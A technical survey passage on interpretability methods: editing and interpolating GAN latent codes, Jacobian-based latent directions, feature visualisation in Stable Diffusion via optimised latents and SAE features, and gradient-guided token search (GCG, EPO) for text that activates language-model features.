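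Codes found in practice differ from random noise. *There and Back Again* (2024) inverted images with DDIM in six diffusion models and found that neighbouring values in the codes were correlated and that traces of the original image were visible in them. *Accelerating Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems through Shortcut Sampling* (2023) inverted 100 ImageNet photographs at full quality and after shrinking them by factors of 2, 4 and 8. The more detail a photograph had lost, the further the predicted noise departed from a normal distribution. This is expected if degraded images are improbable under the model. But DDIM inversion is only approximate, and its numerical errors can also leave patterns in the code. An unusual code is therefore clear evidence about the generator only if the same procedure gives ordinary noise for the generator's own images.

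## Moving through a generator's latent space

After inversion finds an image's latent code, a researcher can edit the code and see how the image changes. They can move between two codes to see how the generator turns one image into another, or try codes near a single one to see how the generator can vary that image.

### Interpolation and memorisation

The simplest path between two codes z_a and z_b is a straight line:

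z(t) = (1 − t) · z_a + t · z_b, with t rising from 0 to 1

Nearly all random Gaussian codes have about the same length, but the midpoint between two of them is typically about 29% shorter. Researchers therefore often rescale the intermediate codes to the usual length.

Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, interpolated between random codes of a GAN trained on bedrooms. All the intermediate images looked like plausible bedrooms, and in one sequence a room without a window slowly gained a giant one. They suggested that sharp transitions can be a sign of memorisation, presumably because a generator that had stored its training photographs would keep producing one of them and then switch to another. Meaningful changes, such as an object appearing, would suggest that the generator had learned something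 more general.

Smooth transitions between images alone are weak evidence against memorisation, since a generator could store two photographs and fade one into the other. Plausible intermediate images are better evidence, because a blend of two bedroom photographs would rarely look like a room.

Abrupt changes can have causes other than memorisation. In *A Topology Layer for Machine Learning*, Brüel-Gabrielsson, Nelson and colleagues (2020) interpolated from a handwritten 1 to a 4, and the extra part of the 4 first appeared as a separate fragment. They then trained the generator for 50 more batches with a loss that penalised disconnected pieces, and the extra part now grew continuously out of the 1. This loss did not use the training images, so it is unlikely to have changed what the generator had memorised.

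### Editing an image with a brush

Interpolation requires a second image. Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold*, instead let a user specify the change with a brush. Their GANs produced 64 × 64 images of shoes, handbags, shirts or outdoor scenes from codes of 100 numbers. An edit works as follows:

1. Invert the photograph to find its code z₀.
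2. Turn each brush stroke into a target v_g for some property f_g of the image. A colour stroke sets the colour of the pixels it covers, and a sketch stroke sets the direction of nearby edges. Dragging a patch sets both at its new position.
3. Start from z₀ and use gradient descent on z to minimise Σ_g ‖f_g(G(z)) − v_g‖² + λ‖z − z₀‖², with λ = 5. The first term measures how far the image is from the user's strokes, and the second keeps the code near its starting point.
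4. Interpolate from z₀ to the new code z₁, and let the user choose any image along the way.
5. Track how each pixel moves and changes colour along this sequence, then apply the same changes to the original photograph.

Each gradient step takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, so the image changes while the user draws. The last step is necessary because the generated image lacks much of the photograph's detail. Simply adding the difference G(z₁) − G(z₀) to the photograph caused artefacts, because the generated and original objects were not perfectly aligned.

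Suppose the two-pixel generator G(h) = (h, h) starts at h = 0.2 and the user paints the first pixel white, a value of 1. With λ = 1, the loss is (h − 1)² + (h − 0.2)². Its gradient at the start is −1.6, so a step of size 0.1 moves h to 0.36, and further steps converge to 0.6. The second pixel also brightens to 0.6, although the user never touched it. Changes outside the brushed area show which parts of an image the generator tends to change together.

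Zhu and colleagues asked people whether images looked realistic:

| Images | Judged realistic |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 91.5% |
| Photographs with edited shape | 48.7% |
| Photographs with edited shape and colour | 25.9% |
| Random images from the GAN | 14.3% |

The edited photographs probably looked better than the GAN's own images because they kept the original texture. G(z₁) is therefore better evidence about the generator than the edited photograph is.

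### Directions from examples

One can find a direction that makes the same change to many images by comparing the codes of images with and without some attribute. For example, Radford and colleagues took the average code of smiling women, subtracted that of neutral women and added that of neutral men, and the generator produced a smiling man. The results were unstable when they used one code of each kind, but consistent when they averaged three. They also made a direction that turned faces from side to side.

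This method finds only attributes that the researcher has thought to look for. Methods based on the generator's derivatives do not need examples.

### The Jacobian

The Jacobian J is a table of derivatives with one row per pixel value and one column per latent number. Its entry in row i and column k is ∂x_i/∂z_k, the rate at which pixel value i changes with latent number k. A small step δ in the code changes the image by about Jδ, and the squared size of that change is

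‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ

An eigenvector of JᵀJ is a direction v for which JᵀJv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. A small step of length ε along v changes the image by about ε√λ. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which the image changes most.

For example, a generator could output three pixels, G(z1, z2) = (z1, z1, 0.1 · z2). Its Jacobian J has rows (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), so JᵀJ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.01). The eigenvectors of JᵀJ lie along the z1 and z2 axes, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.01 respectively.

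| Step of length 1 | Change in the image | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1.41 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.1) | 0.10 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | (0.707, 0.707, 0.071) | 1.00 |

The diagonal step is 45 degrees from the first step, but the changes the two steps produce in the image are only about 4 degrees apart. The angle between two latent directions is therefore a poor guide to how similar their effects are.

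*The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) computed these directions for seven GANs, using a perceptual distance instead of pixel differences. The eigenvalues spanned five to ten orders of magnitude. Because the change in the image scales with the square root of the eigenvalue, a small step along the strongest direction changes the image roughly 300 to 100,000 times as much as an equal step along the weakest. Random directions hide this range because each mixes strong and weak directions. The range shrank when Wang and Ponce shuffled BigGAN's weights, so training accounts for at least part of it.

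In BigGAN, the strongest directions changed which way an animal's head faced, its size and how close it appeared, while weaker ones changed shading or the background. In GANs trained on faces, the strongest directions changed head angle, apparent sex or age.

To find out whether other people saw such changes, Wang and Ponce showed 185 participants sets of five images, all altered along the same direction. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how consistent the change was and how difficult it was to describe.

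| Directions | Saw a change | Consistency | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten strongest | 93.5% | 6.72 | 4.91 |
| Random, excluding the 15 strongest | 89.8% | 6.42 | 4.82 |
| Ten weakest | 48.5% | 6.12 | 5.69 |

The strongest directions produced the largest changes, even though the steps along them were five to ten times smaller. But people found these directions no easier to describe than random ones. A large eigenvalue means that the image changes a lot, but the change may not match a concept people have a word for.

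The eigenvectors are also useful for activation maximisation. When Wang and Ponce searched only the 500 strongest directions of the DGN-AM generator's code, the maximum activations of AlexNet units did not fall.

### Why attributes can change together

An eigenvector of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of G, need not match a single attribute. Suppose z1 controls glasses, z2 controls head angle, and both change the image by the same amount, as in G(z1, z2) = (z1, z2). JᵀJ is then the identity matrix, so every direction is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The calculation therefore doesn't favour a direction that only adds glasses over one that adds glasses and raises the head.

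The training data can cause the same problem. If the people with glasses in the photographs are older on average, a direction found by comparing faces with and without glasses will probably also change age. The direction may reflect a correlation in the data, but the generator may still be able to produce a young person with glasses.

### Directions that hold only locally

The generator in the table is linear, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere. Changing its third pixel to z1 · z2 makes the Jacobian depend on the code. At (0.1, 0), the Jacobian is the same as before, and z2 has little effect. At (3, 0), z2 has a larger effect than z1, since a step of length 1 in z2 changes the image by 3, compared with 1.41 for z1.

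Real GANs seem more stable than this. Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors found at one code and measured how strongly moving along them changed the image at another. They correlated these strengths, on a logarithmic scale, with the eigenvalues at the second code. The average correlation was 0.92 to 0.99 for the GANs not based on StyleGAN. For the two versions of StyleGAN, it was 0.64 to 0.73 for the random code z and 0.87 to 0.89 for w, the code that the mapping network computes from z.

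Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape from the Manifold*, reached a less favourable conclusion about w. Their method, Local Basis, uses only the Jacobian of StyleGAN2's mapping network, which measures how w changes with z, not how the image changes. It finds the directions in which w varies most around the current code. Moving along them keeps w close to codes that the generator normally receives. The calculation takes about 0.05 seconds, whereas an earlier method based on the Jacobian of the whole generator took hours per image.

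A straight line can still leave the region of normal codes over longer distances. Choi and colleagues therefore also take short steps, recompute the directions after each one, and continue along the direction most similar to the previous one.

Choi and colleagues compared Local Basis with GANSpace and SeFa, which use the same directions for every code. GANSpace finds the main directions of variation across many codes, and SeFa derives directions from the first weights applied to the code. They moved 10,000 codes by each of several distances and measured the FID of the resulting faces. GANSpace and SeFa did reasonably well over short distances, but their FID rose sharply over longer ones, while that of Local Basis stayed much lower.

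In one example, following a GANSpace direction for glasses far enough also raised the head, while following the most similar Local Basis direction did not. Choi and colleagues found further examples by manual inspection, so it is unclear how often local directions isolate a single attribute.

They also compared the main local directions at different codes. The directions differed much more between random pairs of codes than between neighbouring ones, though less than randomly chosen directions would. They concluded that the space of w codes is warped and that no fixed set of directions can work well throughout it.

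The two results are compatible. Wang and Ponce's correlation can be high even if the strong directions rotate among themselves, as long as they stay strong and the weak ones stay weak. Their correlation also concerns changes in the image, while Choi and colleagues studied changes in w. A direction found at one code will probably still have a visible effect at other codes, but the effect may differ.

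### Naming directions

In most of these studies, researchers looked at the images and named the directions themselves. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, instead collected descriptions from other people. They used a BigGAN trained on photographs of places and chose directions that leave most of a scene unchanged.

To find such a direction, they start with a random direction d of length 1 and use gradient descent to minimise

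‖G_ℓ(z + d) − G_ℓ(z)‖²

where G_ℓ(z) contains the activations of layer ℓ. They begin with the last layer and work backwards, keeping each layer's directions at right angles to those already chosen for later layers. Different layers control coarse and fine features, so this gives a varied set of changes.

Schwettmann and colleagues found 20 directions for each of 64 codes and applied all 1,280 to four kinds of scene: cottages, kitchens, lakes and outdoor markets. People described the difference between the images before and after each change, giving 5,120 descriptions. These contained 2,800 distinct concepts, of which 1,372 appeared more than once.

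Most descriptions mentioned several changes at once. To separate them, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that each direction is roughly the sum of the directions for the words describing it, and estimated the word directions with a regularised linear regression. For example, if people describe (1, 1) as "snow, dark" and (1, 0) as "snow", the direction for "dark" should be close to (0, 1). They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since "red" means a different colour in "red hair" and "red brick".

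They then tested whether the word directions worked on new images. Participants saw an image and four altered versions of it, and chose the altered version that matched a given word. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| New codes, same kind of scene | 66% |
| A different kind of scene | 39% |
| Two concepts combined | 44% |

Many names therefore also apply to new codes, but they apply much less well to other kinds of scene. The paper states that people recognised concepts across scenes a majority of the time, but its own figure is 39%. The combination test was probably harder than the first test because two of its three wrong answers each contained one of the right concepts.

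Accuracy also depended on the type of word. Among the most frequent words, it averaged 79% for attributes (nearly all of which described colour or light), 64% for objects, and 47% for size, angle and position. Everyone recognised "blue" in kitchens, but only 13% of answers were correct for "wall".

People name a direction after the change they notice, which may not match how the generator organises its images. In a separate comparison, people used 3,156 distinct words to describe the layer-selective directions and 2,316 to describe random ones. However, different people's descriptions of the same direction were only slightly more similar in meaning for layer-selective directions than for random ones (0.393 against 0.375 on an automatic measure). People can describe almost any visible change, so a label has to be tested on new images before it counts as evidence of a reusable direction.

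### What carries over to diffusion models

Interpolation also works in diffusion models, with the starting noise as the code, but it can produce much more abrupt changes. In *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025) studied this using a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They chose three random noise codes and mixed them in varying proportions to make 60,000 images, all with the same prompt. They repeated this for two more sets of codes.

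The images formed distinct regions, which Lobashev and colleagues call phases. Within a region, images changed gradually along a straight line. At some boundaries, changing the mixing proportions by 10⁻⁵ could switch the image from a mountain to a lion. When the researchers magnified a boundary, they kept finding similar patterns until they reached the limit of the computer's precision.

They suggest that sharp transitions occur because natural images fall into separate groups, while the starting noise forms a single continuous cloud. Suppose a model must turn a normally distributed number into a value very close to either −1 or 1, with equal probability. Some neighbouring inputs near zero must then give opposite outputs, whether or not the model has memorised anything. This is another reason not to treat sharp transitions as evidence of memorisation.

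The prompt, "High quality picture, 4k, detailed", named no subject, which probably left room for jumps between unrelated subjects. *Geometric Decoupling* (2026) proposes comparing prompts by following a smooth path through the noise, recording the model's final latents for each prompt, and measuring how irregular the path of those latents is, including rare large jumps.

Lobashev and colleagues also looked for smoother curved paths, but these were little better than straight lines. The average perceptual length was 3.12 for the curved paths and 3.17 for straight lines, with standard deviations of about 0.2.

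Editing by gradient also works with a denoising process in place of the GAN. Augustin and colleagues edited photographs this way, using the same principle as the brush but with a neuron's activation as the target.

Jacobian methods are harder to apply to diffusion models because backpropagating through every denoising step takes a lot of computation. Lobashev and colleagues instead estimated the Jacobian by changing the code slightly and measuring the effect. The resulting paths turned frequently, which they attribute to noise in these estimates. They also cite 2023 work by Park and colleagues, who used the Jacobian of a diffusion model's internal features instead of its images, much as Local Basis computes the Jacobian only as far as w.

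People could describe and test directions in a diffusion model as they do in a GAN, since this requires only pairs of images. Choosing the directions layer by layer would be harder, because a diffusion model runs the same layers at every denoising step. A direction that leaves a layer's output unchanged at the first step may still alter it at a later one.

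## Visualising features inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model can also be the network under study. Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of a picture rather than from its pixels. An encoder compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into a picture. A network called a U-Net removes noise from the latent in many steps. At each step, it receives the noisy latent, the prompt and a step number t, which falls from about 1,000 (pure noise) to 1 (almost clean).

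In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski adapt activation maximisation to the U-Net. Their method, latent visualization by optimization (LVO), searches for a latent that strongly activates one of the U-Net's features at a chosen step.

### Why the step matters

The same feature can play different roles at different steps. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate SAEs on the first, middle and last steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Using only first-step features, they predicted where objects would appear in the final picture. The average overlap between the predicted and actual areas was 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. At that step, the model's own estimate of the final picture was still unrecognisable.

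Amplifying features had different effects at different stages. Early on, it could move a bee, a book or a dog into a chosen quarter of the picture. In the middle stage, the objects stayed where they were, but the picture could take on a cartoon style. Near the end, only fine texture changed.

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) found a similar order without making visualisations. They trained a language model to take Stable Diffusion 3.5's activations at a single step and answer questions about the final picture. Its answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved only slightly between steps 6 and 21 of 28, while its answers about textures, clothing and colours improved considerably. Anyone visualising a feature therefore has to specify the step.

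### From a feature to an image

LVO works as follows:

1. **Choose the steps.** Run the model on its training prompts and record the 20 most active features at each step. A feature's activity at a step is how often it appears among those 20. Select up to three peaks in its activity, at least 100 steps apart, and make a separate visualisation for each.
2. **Make a starting image.** Generate a picture while amplifying the feature, which researchers call steering. At each step where the feature is normally active, this adds λd to the layer's activations, where d is the feature's direction and λ is proportional to its highest recorded activation. Encode the picture to get the first latent, z.
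3. **Add noise.** Mix z with fresh random noise ε in the proportions the U-Net expects at step t: z_noisy = √ᾱ · z + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε. The model's noise schedule fixes ᾱ for each step.
4. **Update the latent.** Run the U-Net on z_noisy, and use the gradient with respect to z to increase the feature's activation minus the penalties. Return to step 3, for 100 updates in total.
5. **Decode z** into a picture.

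The third step adds noise to the latent so that it resembles the inputs the U-Net was trained on. If ᾱ is 0.25, for example, those inputs were half the clean latent plus 0.87 times the noise. A clean latent would resemble an input from a much later stage of generation. The added noise improved some visualisations and made others worse, so the researchers tried both versions for each feature and kept the one that looked better.

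Optimising the latent also avoids backpropagating through the autoencoder, which would have been about ten times slower. The autoencoder's extra convolutional layers would also have added checkerboard patterns to the gradient.

### Penalties for the latent

The decoder creates a problem that pixel optimisation does not have. Latents normally have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1, so most values lie between −3 and 3. The decoder rarely saw values outside this range during training, and it turns them into oversaturated or overexposed pictures. LVO adds two penalties to prevent this:

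- **Range penalty:** the mean of ReLU(|z| − 3)² over all the values in the latent
- **Moment penalty:** |mean(z)| + |standard deviation(z) − 1|

The range penalty discourages individual extreme values. The moment penalty prevents the latent as a whole from drifting away from its usual average or spread. Each can miss a problem that the other catches, as two latents with 50 values show:

| Latent | Range penalty | Moment penalty |
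|---|---|---|
| One value of 5, one of −5, the rest 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| All values equal to 2 | 0 | 3 |

Szokalski and Modrzejewski gave the range penalty a weight of 0.5. On several raw channels, this improved the colour balance and reduced extreme highlights, while larger weights turned the colours grey. The moment penalty did not reliably help with raw channels, so they used it only for SAE features. Total variation and smoothing the gradient helped with raw channels but washed out the images for SAE features.

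The penalties can also change what a picture seems to show. For SAE feature 14, weak regularisation gave a muddy texture that resembled a crowd. Adding the moment penalty, or increasing the random shifts and rotations, produced cables, which matched the feature's dataset examples. The researchers suggest that the stronger settings helped the optimisation escape a poor local maximum. The feature might also respond to both patterns, and the settings determine which one appears.

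### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

The experiment used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles. It examined one layer in the second half of the U-Net with an SAE from *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025). Cywiński and Deja had built the SAE to remove unwanted concepts from generated images. They trained this one SAE on activations from all 50 steps of their generation process, so a feature number refers to the same direction at every step, and visualisations of one feature can be compared across steps.

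Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned the method on the layer's first 30 channels and the first 30 SAE features, then applied it to other features. The table shows their four main examples. The normal range is the activation they observed when the model generated ordinary pictures. They did not give this range for the last feature.

| Target | Normal range | Highest activation in LVO | What the images showed |
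|---|---|---|---|
| Raw channel 25 | 3 to 5 | 14.3 | A mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur |
| Raw channel 1214 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 11.7 | Butterfly shapes at one step, noise at two others |
| SAE feature 9984 | Up to 3 or 4 | 10.6 | Strokes running diagonally from top left to bottom right |
| SAE feature 10331 | Not given | 6.7 | A human figure at two of three steps |

The most interesting result concerns feature 9984. Its dataset examples shared a diagonal composition, which was easy to miss because they had no object or texture in common. The optimised images showed this composition at every selected step and with different random seeds.

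Raw channel 25 and SAE feature 9984 both reached activations nearly three times the top of their normal ranges, but only feature 9984 produced a clear image. The researchers conclude that the raw channels are polysemantic. That seems less certain for channel 25, because all its dataset examples were animals. It might respond to animals in general, in which case a mixture of animal parts would be a reasonable image of what it detects.

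The comparison favours SAE features, but it does not show how often they give clear images. Three of the four main examples come from outside the first 30 channels and features, and the paper does not count successes and failures. The researchers chose the settings and judged the resulting images entirely by eye, without independent raters. They note that there is no accepted measure of whether people can interpret an image.

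### How much the starting image determines

Starting from the steered image was essential. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared it with starting from random noise on six raw channels and six SAE features, chosen because their steered images looked promising. Without the steered image, all 12 visualisations collapsed into noise. But an earlier, simpler version of LVO had produced clear geometric and colour patterns for early layers, so the difficulty seems to increase with depth.

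The final picture may therefore mostly reproduce the starting one. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), the averaged photographs that separated a unit's facets also supplied a blurry outline for the optimisation to fill in. Nguyen and colleagues warn of adversarial examples, which still look like the starting photograph. Similarly, SAE feature 10331 at t = 121 produced a plain picture resembling the steered image, and the activation reached only 1.8.

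The optimisation can move far enough to replace the starting image. It uses Adam with a learning rate of 0.05, which typically changes each value by up to about 0.05 per update. Over 100 updates, a value could move by about 5, most of the distance from −3 to 3. However, running 1,000 or 2,000 updates at this rate brought back fine noise, so the clear pictures depend on stopping early as well as on a good starting image.

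Feature 9984 provides the best evidence that optimised images can differ from the steered images they start from. Its steered images were mostly uniform grey-beige strokes with no consistent diagonal, but its optimised images had one. For feature 10331, the steered images were mostly a uniform grey-blue, but human figures appeared in the optimised images at two steps. The optimisation must have added these patterns or greatly strengthened faint traces of them.

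Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence, because every starting image for a feature came from amplifying that same feature. Optimising feature 9984 from the steered image of an unrelated feature would be a better test. If diagonal strokes still appeared, its own steered image would only have helped the optimisation avoid noise, whereas if they disappeared, that image would have supplied part of the pattern. Comparing features can also expose patterns that come from the seed. During tuning, one seed produced the same house-like shape for a raw channel and for unrelated channels.

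### Causes and effects of a feature

Optimisation shows which inputs activate a feature, while steering shows how the output changes when the feature becomes stronger. An SAE uses separate weights for the two, with an encoder that measures how active a feature is and a decoder that determines what the feature adds to the layer.

For example, suppose a feature's activation is ReLU(2x1 − x2), where x1 and x2 are the brightness of the first and second input pixels, and increasing the activation by 1 brightens the second output pixel by 1. Optimising the input to maximise the activation gives an image with a bright first pixel and a dark second one. Steering the feature upwards brightens the second pixel and leaves the first unchanged. Both results are correct, but a researcher couldn't predict either one from the other.

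In language models, the text that activates a feature can differ from the text that amplifying it produces. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave SAE features in two Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score measures how well the words that activate a feature match the words associated with its direction. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those associated words. Few features scored highly on both. One feature responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing a sentence after "primary". High input scores were most common in early layers, and high output scores in late ones.

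In image generators, how well a feature's effects match what activates it varies between layers. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, used steering to visualise SAE features in SDXL Turbo, a fast diffusion model. They amplified or suppressed a feature in an existing picture, or gave the model an empty prompt and activated only that feature in its block of layers. In a block that controls composition, suppressing a feature removed the objects it had responded to, such as strings of lights or umbrellas, so its effect matched what activated it well. In another block, features had clear dataset examples, but activating them with an empty prompt gave abstract pictures that were hard to relate to those examples.

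These results may partly explain why steering was uninformative in the LVO experiment. Surkov and colleagues found that features in a third block produced little more than textures when added across the whole picture with an empty prompt, but made precise changes when added to a small area. LVO's steering formula adds the feature everywhere. Local steering might have revealed more about feature 9984's effects, although a diagonal composition involves the whole picture.

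A feature that is easy to interpret may still work poorly for editing images. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) select features in diffusion transformers using the image patches that activate them, then test separately whether amplifying those features has the intended effect. In one attempt to make a dress red, doubling the steering strength brought the dress no closer to the description but nearly doubled the change in the rest of the picture.

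### Turning a changed feature back into an image

Steering can also help explain models that do not generate images. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied SAE features in two vision encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Their method changes one feature and uses a separately trained decoder to turn the encoder's activations back into a picture. For an image patch with activations h, it computes

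h′ = h + (γ − 1) · s · d

where s is the feature's strength, d is its decoder direction and γ is the scaling factor. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. Adding only this difference keeps the SAE's other reconstruction errors out of the picture.

The dataset examples for one feature suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's position or to a bird in flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail bright white, which suggested that it responded to colour.

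To test whether such pictures improve explanations, Gu and colleagues gave an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. They tested 1,000 features for each combination of four datasets and two encoders. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight combinations; guessing would score 50%.

| Evidence | Without reconstructions | With reconstructions |
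|---|---|---|
| Text description | 63.6% | Not included in this test |
| Photographs with high activations | 66.8% | 67.5% |
| Photographs with high and low activations | 71.7% | 72.7% |

The reconstructions helped by only about one percentage point. Adding photographs with low activations helped about five times as much and required no decoder.

Gu and colleagues also fed the reconstructed pictures back into the encoder. The feature's activation rose or fell as intended only 64.4% of the time. In the other cases, either the decoder did not render the change accurately, or the picture showed an effect of the feature that does not activate the feature itself.

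A similar test used features that summarise the whole image. Changing the patches directly along the gradient raised the average target activation by 342.5 inside the encoder, but after decoding and re-encoding, the activation was 18.5 lower than in the unedited reconstruction. An equally large change built from 256 SAE directions raised it by 99.8 inside the encoder and by 33.9 after re-encoding. Much of the increase from following the gradient evidently did not carry over into anything visible in the decoded image.

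A researcher could apply the same check to LVO by decoding the optimised latent for feature 9984, encoding the picture again, adding the usual noise and testing whether the activation is still close to 10.6. A large fall would mean the activation depended on details of the latent that the picture does not show.

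## Finding text that activates a language model's features

Text, unlike an image, cannot be changed by a tiny amount. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The first layer looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and later layers compute their activations from these embeddings. Backpropagation can show how to change an embedding to increase a feature's activation, but even a slightly changed embedding no longer matches any token.

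Suppose each embedding has two numbers, e1 and e2, and a feature's activation is 3e1 − e1² + e2. If the prompt is the single token "the", with the embedding (0, 0), the gradient is (3, 1). A step of size 0.1 moves the embedding to (0.3, 0.1). If "the" is still the nearest token, rounding to a real token moves the embedding back to (0, 0).

One can also optimise the embeddings freely and round them only at the end, but Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, warn that the rounded text can have a low activation. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) optimised continuous input vectors for single neurons in BERT and compared them with the embeddings of real words, without rounding them. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, used the Gumbel-softmax,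 the smooth approximation with which DEXTER chooses words. Their texts activated neurons more strongly than the best texts from a large collection. According to Thompson et al., the Gumbel-softmax approach had moderate success on small models but failed on BERT.

### Using the gradient to choose replacements

The usual solution is to work only with real tokens and use the gradient to decide which replacements to try. A one-hot vector represents a token as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, where the token's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's embedding and, unlike a lookup, multiplication has a gradient.

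If g is the gradient with respect to the current token's embedding E_u, the estimated gain from replacing that token with token v is g · (E_v − E_u). One backward pass provides this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. In the example, the estimates for three possible replacements for "the" are:

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
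| "tree" | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| "cat" | (1, 0.5) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| "dog" | (3, 0) | 9 | 0 |

"Dog" has the highest estimate but does not raise the activation at all, because it is too far from "the" for the gradient to be accurate. The search therefore has to test the promising replacements by running the model on them. The standard version is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, describe as follows:

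1. Start with a prompt of random tokens.
2. Estimate the gain from every possible replacement at every position.
3. Make a set of candidate prompts by replacing one token with a random choice from those with the highest estimates, such as the top 512.
4. Run the model on each candidate and keep the one with the highest activation.
5. Return to step 2.

### Trading activation against fluency

GCG usually produces a jumble of languages, punctuation and word fragments. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues developed from GCG, adds a penalty for improbable text. For a prompt t of n tokens, it maximises

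L(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t), where H(t) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1))

Here f(t) is the feature's activation and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the earlier ones. H(t) is the cross-entropy, which is low when the text is easy to predict. The weight λ sets how much activation the search trades for fluency.

The table shows the formula applied to two prompts that EPO found for a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B. Extracts of the same length from a large text collection have an average cross-entropy of 3.7.

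| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A readable instruction ending in "so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
| Broken fragments ending in "example," | 10.16 | 8.16 | 9.34 | 2.00 |

The best λ differs between features, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. In each iteration, each of the eight prompts produces 32 variants, and EPO keeps the best of the 256 for each λ. The final prompts range from fluent but weakly activating to strongly activating but garbled. Every 30 iterations, EPO discards all but one prompt and rebuilds the set from it, which helps the search escape local maxima.

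The restarts do not solve the problem completely. In 60 runs on the neuron in the table, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Thompson and colleagues point out that replacing one token at a time works badly when an important word consists of two tokens, because changing either one alone produces nonsense.

The runs showed clearly that this neuron responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", to misspellings such as "exmaple", and to combinations such as "ie for example" that would be almost impossible to find in a text collection. Below an activation of 5, however, it also responded to many unrelated things. A second neuron was hard to interpret even at high activations, because its prompts contained list numbers, words for components and the word "depending".

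EPO's advantage over dataset examples depends on how strange the text is allowed to be. Thompson and colleagues compared the two methods on random directions in Pythia's activations. EPO did better than a scan of 100 million tokens when it could return any text, but slightly worse when they accepted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6.

### EPO on sparse autoencoder features

Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, applied EPO to SAE features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. The optimized prompts mostly matched what the dataset examples suggested. But for one feature that seemed to respond to prohibitions, the prompts were mostly about meetings, and the researchers concluded that their first interpretation was wrong.

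The fluency penalty was sometimes misleading. At the start of a text, Gemma gave high probability to odd fragments such as "increa" and "maneu", so the penalty favoured prompts that began with them. Putting the usual opening of a chat message before each prompt prevented this. For features that depended only on the last few tokens, a stronger penalty made the earlier text more fluent but no more informative.

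### ContextBench and the case for fluency

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) argue in *ContextBench* that fluent prompts are more likely to occur in real use and reveal more about how a model works. Their benchmark includes 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It counts only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, because higher values indicate garbled text and very low values often indicate repetition. To check this measure, the researchers had five people rate the fluency of 80 sentences that the methods generated for a separate story task. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy.

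Graham and colleagues also developed two extensions of EPO that can change many tokens at once:

- **EPO-Assist** shows its current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 iterations and adds the new prompts that GPT-4o writes.
- **EPO-Inpainting** keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, plus a random selection of the others, every 15 iterations. A language model that can fill gaps then rewrites the rest.

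The table shows average activations for the Gemma features, where 1 is the activation of the strongest dataset example. GPT-4o worked from dataset examples and a description of each feature, without gradients.

| Method | Cross-entropy from 3 to 9 | All outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| GCG | 2.11 | 2.18 |
| EPO | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 3.54 |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 3.81 |

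EPO-Inpainting beat EPO on 60% of features, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.5% to 69.6%. EPO-Assist beat EPO on 57%, but its interval of 47.4% to 66.3% includes 50%, which would mean no advantage.

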